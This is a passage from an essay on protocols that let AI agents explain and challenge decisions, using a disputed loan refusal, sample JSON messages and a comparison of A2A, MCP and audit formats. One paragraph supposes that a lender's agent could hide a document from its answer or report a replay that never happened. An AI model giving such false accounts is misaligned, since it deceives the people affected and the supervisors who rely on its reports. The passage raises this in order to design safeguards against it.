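      "who can review": "data protection authority" },
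    { "id": "c",
      "claim": "Payslip A is the most recent",
      "label": "self-report",
      "check": "none" } ] }
```

The applicant's agent accepts claims a and b, disputes claim c, and asks what would have happened with the other payslip.

```
{ "message": 3,
  "type": "challenge",
  "disputes": "claim c",
  "evidence": "payslip B, which has a later date",
  "what if": "income of 3,200 euros" }
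```

The lender's system compares the dates and replays the run from the scoring call onwards, ten times with the new income and ten times with the old one.

```
{ "message": 4,
  "type": "check result",
  "about": "message 3",
  "run by": "lender",
  "approved with 3,200": "10 of 10",
  "approved with 1,900": "0 of 10",
  "new claim": { "id": "d",
    "claim": "Using payslip A led to the refusal",
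    "label": "tested cause" },
  "withdrawn": "claim c",
  "not tested": "why the retrieval agent chose payslip A",
  "next step": "an employee reviews the application" }
```

The last message is for the applicant, and her agent passes it on unchanged so that she has the lender's own words.

```
{ "message": 5,
  "type": "plain version",
  "for": "applicant",
  "based on": "claims a and d",
  "text": "We refused your loan because our system used an
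    old payslip for 1,900 euros a month. With an income of
    3,200 euros, it would have approved the loan. An employee
    will now review your application." }
```

The replay shows what the system would have decided with 3,200 euros, but the lender's agent doesn't approve the loan on that basis. Payslip B could be a forgery, so the employee may still want to check with the applicant's employer. Message 4 also has a line on what nobody has tested. The lender's developer would start there, but the applicant can ignore it.

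### What existing protocols supply

The two best-known protocols for agents both changed in 2026. According to the developer's guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the specification for version 1.0 of A2A froze on 12 March. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that firms already use it in financial services. The foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, which connects agents to tools and data and had a major revision on 28 July.

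The table compares both with Sharif's Agent Audit Trail and with PyXMas, the library for exchanging explanations of recommendations. The column for A2A includes its traceability extension.

| Requirement | A2A | Model Context Protocol | Agent Audit Trail | PyXMas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable identifier | For each task | For each trace, if the client sends one | For each record and session | No, but messages repeat the recommendation |
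| Typed questions | No | No | No | "Why" and "why not" |
| Links to evidence | Files and web links | Links to resources | Hashes | No |
| Labels for kinds of claim | No | No | Only when a record was written and by what | No |
| Results of checks | No | No | Only whether a policy allowed the action | No |
| Reasons across delegation | Nested calls, without reasons | Linked traces, without reasons | Hash of the delegated task, and its limits | No |
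| Version for each audience | Client lists the file types it accepts | No | No | Can ask for a clearer answer |
| Follow-up and challenge | New task that refers to the old one | Server can ask for missing information | No | Yes |
| Refusal with a ground | General error messages | General error messages | Codes for blocked actions | No |
| Retention | Agent may delete finished tasks | No | At least 12 months for high-risk systems | No |

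PyXMas covers most of the dialogue but almost none of the evidence, and the Agent Audit Trail does the opposite. None of the four distinguishes recorded facts from a model's account of itself. Adding that distinction would probably be the most useful improvement.

In A2A, a finished task accepts no further messages. To ask about the refusal, an agent would have to open a new task that refers to the old one, which works only if the lender's agent hasn't deleted the old one. A2A also assumes that agents are opaque to each other, so neither has to reveal its thoughts, plans or tools. The lender's agent can still explain a decision by making a few claims about it without revealing the rest.

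Other standards work in 2026 has concentrated on records and permissions. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), an Internet-Draft, lists 39 requirements for agent protocols, but none is for explaining a decision. Under the closest one, an agent that pauses to ask for permission must include enough context for an informed choice, including the planned action and its possible consequences. In another use case, agents exchange their reasoning until they reach a shared conclusion, but the only requirement this adds is for delivering messages to a group.

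*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format intended to help show that a record of an agent's behaviour is truthful. The format would support the "recorded fact" label but not the other two.

Extending an existing protocol is probably the easiest way to add the missing pieces. Stephens and colleagues note that anyone can define and publish an extension to A2A, and the communications company Twilio has already built one that reports how quickly an agent responds. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes a formal process through which an experimental extension can become official. An agent that supported an explanation extension would announce it, so the applicant's agent would know before applying whether it could ask questions later.

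### Where the requirements conflict

Evidence can contain personal data and trade secrets. If the applicant asks why the lender approved her colleague, the evidence is in the colleague's file. The applicant's agent would learn too little if it received only hashes, as in Sharif's format. A link that opens only for people entitled to the document would work better. The applicant could open her own payslips, and a supervisor could also open the scoring formula.

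Even a refusal to answer can reveal private information. If a stranger asked about the applicant's loan and the lender's agent replied, "We can't discuss that refusal with you," the stranger would learn that the lender had refused the applicant. The A2A specification advises agents to return the same error whether a task doesn't exist or the sender has no right to see it. The lender's agent should therefore give a reason only after the sender has proved that it acts for the applicant.

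What-if questions could help people game the scoring. If each answer included a score, two answers would reveal the weight a linear tool gives to income. The lender's agent in the exchange therefore reports only approvals and refusals. Even so, someone who knows that 1,900 euros is too little and 3,200 is enough could find the threshold to the nearest euro in 11 questions, by halving the range each time.

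The lender could limit what-if questions to figures from documents already in the file. But in the EU it may have to disclose the threshold anyway, and knowing it does little to help an applicant cheat if she needs a genuine payslip to prove her income. Checking payslips protects the lender better than secrecy does. Secrecy is easier to justify for details that applicants can easily change, such as the stated purpose of a loan.

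Tests also take time and computing power. The original run took seven seconds, so 20 full replays, one after another, would take more than two minutes. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would need 20,000 extra runs to test every decision. If one applicant in 50 disputed the decision and the lender tested only those cases, it would need 400. It makes sense to answer from the records at once and run a test only if the applicant disputes the decision. The lender must still keep the records for all 1,000, because it can't know in advance who will ask.

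Baskar and colleagues' protocol does not account for the resources that communication uses, and its agents must finish one exchange before starting another. A2A suits slow tests better, because a task can stay open while the lender's system works on it, and the applicant's agent can be notified when the task is done.

The hardest conflict is with a lender that wants to hide its mistake. Its agent could leave payslip B out of an answer, or report a replay that never took place. The AGTP-LOG draft, hosted by the IETF, has the platform sign the log, but this helps little if the lender runs the platform. The draft also envisages platforms that witness one another's logs, which would help more, but it leaves the full procedures to a later version.

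Two further rules would make it riskier for the lender to hide payslip B. At the time of each decision, the lender would have to give an outside body a hash of every document in the file. Its answers would also have to list every document the system opened but didn't use. An answer that left out payslip B would then be false, not just incomplete, and a supervisor with access to the file could prove it. Neither rule would expose a false account of why the retrieval agent chose payslip A; only a test by someone other than the lender could do that.

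### Would testing and liability do more?

A sceptic could argue that regulators should ignore a system's reasons, test its decisions, and make the lender pay for the wrong ones. A tester could submit invented files with two payslips each and count the wrong refusals. A lender that owed compensation for each one would have a strong reason to find the cause itself, and nobody else would have to judge whether an agent's account was faithful. The experiments on supervision support this view, since explanations often did little to help people catch errors.

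The sceptic is largely right about how to decide whether a system is fit for use. A lender with little money to spare should spend it on tests before explanations. But tests find only the faults that testers think to look for, and they can miss rare ones. If the retrieval agent picks the old payslip in 1% of files with two payslips, a test of 100 such files has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even if a test does find the fault, this applicant can't learn from it that she is one of the people affected.

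Holding a company liable also requires explanations. The applicant can't claim compensation for a mistake she never discovers. If the lender blames the retrieval vendor, a court has to find out which company's step caused the refusal. Still, the objection is a good reason to keep the requirements modest. The applicant needs to know which payslip the lender used, so a protocol should require recorded facts and could leave self-reports optional.

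### Is it too early for a standard?

Protocols for agents are changing so fast that any new standard could soon be out of date. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A is now wrong at the level of individual fields. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions and marked the protocol's logging feature for eventual removal, recommending OpenTelemetry as one replacement. Methods for finding causes are even less settled, and two of them can identify different steps of the same run as the cause. A standard that required one of these methods now might commit lenders to poor explanations for years. Companies might also fill in the required fields and assume that nothing more is needed.

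These are strong reasons not to standardise how to find a cause, but much weaker reasons not to standardise identifiers, question types and labels, which would be useful whichever method turns out best. A claim labelled "tested cause" could name the method behind it. An extension to the Model Context Protocol also limits the damage from a bad first attempt, because it has its own version number and can change without a new version of the whole protocol.

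Waiting also has a drawback, because if a lender doesn't keep the search results and the model version today, no later protocol will let anyone replay the refusal under the original conditions. Lenders could therefore begin with identifiers, evidence links and retention, which existing formats partly cover. A few companies could then try typed questions and labels in an extension, and see whether their agents settle disputes such as the one over the payslip more often than with free text.
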